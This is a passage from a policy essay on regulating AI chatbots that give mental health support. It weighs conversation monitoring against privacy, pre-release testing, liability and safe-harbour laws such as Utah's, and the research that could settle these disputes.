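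Monitoring is harder to reconcile with the interests of users. The psychologists' advisory describes human audits of a representative sample of conversations as the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks. It also proposes a right to "mental privacy", which would protect data that AI can use to infer someone's mental state without their conscious disclosure. Detecting hints of suicidal thinking requires that kind of inference, and the advisory doesn't state which should take priority. It also recommends that developers limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuing relationship, although a system needs memory to detect risk that builds up over several days.

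Testing products before release would avoid some of the intrusion. In a comment to the FDA, researchers convened by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) proposed an independent evaluator, modelled on a US government programme that tests face recognition software submitted by its makers. Developers would have to give evaluators access to the version that the public uses, because the version available to researchers often behaves differently. The evaluator could then run simulated conversations instead of reading real ones. The researchers warn that simulated patients may not behave like real ones, so regulators would probably still need some real conversations, preferably from volunteers.

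The same researchers propose requiring companies to offer a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots, with stronger safeguards. This would give regulators a defined product to examine. It would help the woman less, because she began with a breathing exercise in the assistant she used for work and might never have thought of herself as wanting therapy. The separate version would also be a declared therapy product, which the FDA could regulate as a device and Illinois could ban. Unless those laws changed, companies would be required to build something they might not be allowed to sell. The researchers assume that people will keep using language models for support whatever the rules, which is a good reason to put safeguards in the ordinary version as well.

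### Rely on liability, with or without a safe harbour

Liability doesn't depend on a threshold or a definition of therapy. A company that has said nothing about mental health can still be held liable for harm it should have foreseen. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that Congress should write this principle into statute because parents shouldn't have to bear the burden of unsafe design. A statute could also settle whether a chatbot's developer owes its users a duty, which families must now argue case by case.

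The drawback of liability is that courts mostly see the failures. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about stopping antidepressants, and its answers keep 1,000 people from stopping dangerously fast but injure ten others. The ten can sue the company, which receives no payment for helping the 1,000. If the assistant refuses all such questions, the company avoids the ten lawsuits, and the 1,000 people it would have helped will probably never know. Fear of liability can therefore lead to the same refusals as classifying the assistant as a medical device. Logs and safety tests also become evidence in court, so a company may prefer not to investigate a problem it suspects.

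Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* takes this reasoning furthest. It argues that the evidence increasingly supports a more optimistic view of chatbots than the usual story, and that lawmakers should consider shields like Section 230 so that developers keep improving their support for distressed users. The concern about incentives is sound, but the remedy goes too far. Section 230 generally protects a service even if it was careless. A similar shield for chatbots would protect a company whether or not it had tested its advice on antidepressants, which would remove a reason to test.

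A safe harbour preserves that reason by protecting only companies that meet a standard. It could also fill a gap for products outside FDA review, which, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026), have no accepted standard that patients can use to evaluate them or companies can use to limit their legal risk. The proposals differ mainly in how much they would require. ALEC's *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, a model policy from a network of mostly conservative state legislators, would require transparency and offer a voluntary safe harbour for responsible development. Jacob Ward's *Independent Validation of AI Mental-Health Safety Measures Act*, a bill drafted by a journalist, would require developers to submit their safeguards to independent researchers and penalise those that didn't. Palmer and Schwan prefer voluntary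 certification for non-prescription tools, backed by continuous monitoring and independent audits.

All of these depend on a good standard, and none yet exists for general assistants. CHAI's *Wellness Applications*, a guide from the Coalition for Health AI, applies most directly to purpose-built apps, although it says that several of its practices, including harm reduction, are relevant when a general assistant serves as wellness support. The Stanford researchers say that no benchmark is complex enough to certify a model as a therapist. Until such a benchmark exists, a safe harbour should protect a company only from claims about the danger it has tested for. Otherwise, a developer whose model passed a test on suicide could use the result to defeat a claim about sertraline.

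### How well Utah's safe harbour works

Utah has the most developed safe harbour in force, the affirmative defence in its mental health chatbot law. To use it, a supplier must write and file a policy that describes fifteen kinds of procedure. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), these include identifying "reasonably foreseeable adverse outcomes" and responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models and their training data, which could be difficult for a firm that builds on another company's model.

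The most important requirement is that the policy describe how the supplier tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. In MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, calls this "one of my favorite provisions" in any legislation. Barkley says lawmakers often expect perfection from AI, whereas this standard requires only that it do no worse than a person.

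Utah's test, which compares a chatbot's risks with a therapist's, is appealing but hard to apply. The law doesn't specify which harms to count or how to measure them in therapy, where nobody records every bad session. Many users also can't get a therapist. A chatbot somewhat riskier than a therapist would fail the test even if it were much safer than leaving someone alone with panic attacks.

The state's consumer protection division must give suppliers a way to file their policies, but the law doesn't require it to review them, and MultiState notes that suppliers needn't publish them. Scrutiny comes only in a dispute, when the supplier has to prove that it was complying with its entire policy. This gives suppliers a reason to follow their policies, but also to write vague ones, because a policy that promises less is easier to follow.

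The protection is also narrow. It covers only licensing actions, not suits by injured users, which are the larger risk for a company such as OpenAI. The developer of a general assistant would also have to file a document stating the "intended purposes" of its "mental health chatbot", and the FDA could cite that document as evidence of a medical purpose. The developer's lawyers would probably advise against filing. The defence therefore gives developers of general assistants little protection for what they would have to do, though it could work for the developer of a dedicated app who worries mainly about practising therapy without a licence.

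Utah has also made an agreement with the developer of one app, ElizaChat, which schools can offer to teenagers. The developer agreed that the app would pass severe cases to trusted adults, and in return it gets 30 days to correct the app if conversations drift into what legally counts as therapy. This approach suits products whose use changes during a conversation, as it did in the panic attack case, but officials can't negotiate such terms with every developer. A separate Utah law, SB 226, has a safe harbour for suppliers that clearly disclose that users are talking to AI, even in mental health conversations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. However, disclosure doesn't make a sertraline schedule safer. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, would authorise a state office to write safe harbour standards by rule. Officials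 could revise these standards more easily than a statute as models change.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. The psychiatrist John Torous (2025) told a House committee that no well-designed, replicated research showed that any chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improves clinical outcomes. According to Reason's essay, such products are "successfully helping people". The two disagree less than they seem to, because Therabot's result is promising but comes from a single trial. More trials with better comparison groups would narrow the disagreement.

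Researchers could also measure the effects of refusals. With users' consent, a developer could randomly assign people who ask for help with anxiety to receive either CBT exercises or encouragement to find a therapist, then ask both groups a month later how they were and whether they had found care. If most of the second group had found a therapist, the access objection would be much weaker. If most had found no care, rules that cause refusals would be much harder to defend. Nobody could ethically run the same experiment with dangerous medication advice, but the case for caution is already strongest there.

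Other disagreements would remain even after trials. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts on technology, policy and clinical care. The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be proportionate to its guaranteed benefits, but disagreed about the right proportion. They considered a therapy chatbot that, like a breakthrough drug, could cure a severe, otherwise untreatable illness but put a few users' lives at risk. Some found it responsible, while others had serious reservations. The experts also disagreed about tools that, like nutritional supplements, carry little risk and guarantee little benefit.

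Suppose researchers established that, of the 20 million people who use an assistant for therapy, two million feel much better and 20 die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who adds up benefits and harms might keep the assistant as it is. Someone else might accept these figures but hold that a company has no right to improve some users' lives if others die as a result. The comparison with drugs doesn't settle this disagreement, because no doctor has judged that the assistant suits these users.

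The privacy dispute is similar, because measuring accuracy doesn't determine how much scanning people who are in no danger should have to accept. People also disagree about what a company owes to adults who use its product in a way it has asked them not to. Some think the woman's late-night question about sertraline is her own decision about her own body, and the developer owes her little more than honesty. Others think a company that can foresee the question, and has built something that will answer it, is already partly responsible for what she does next.
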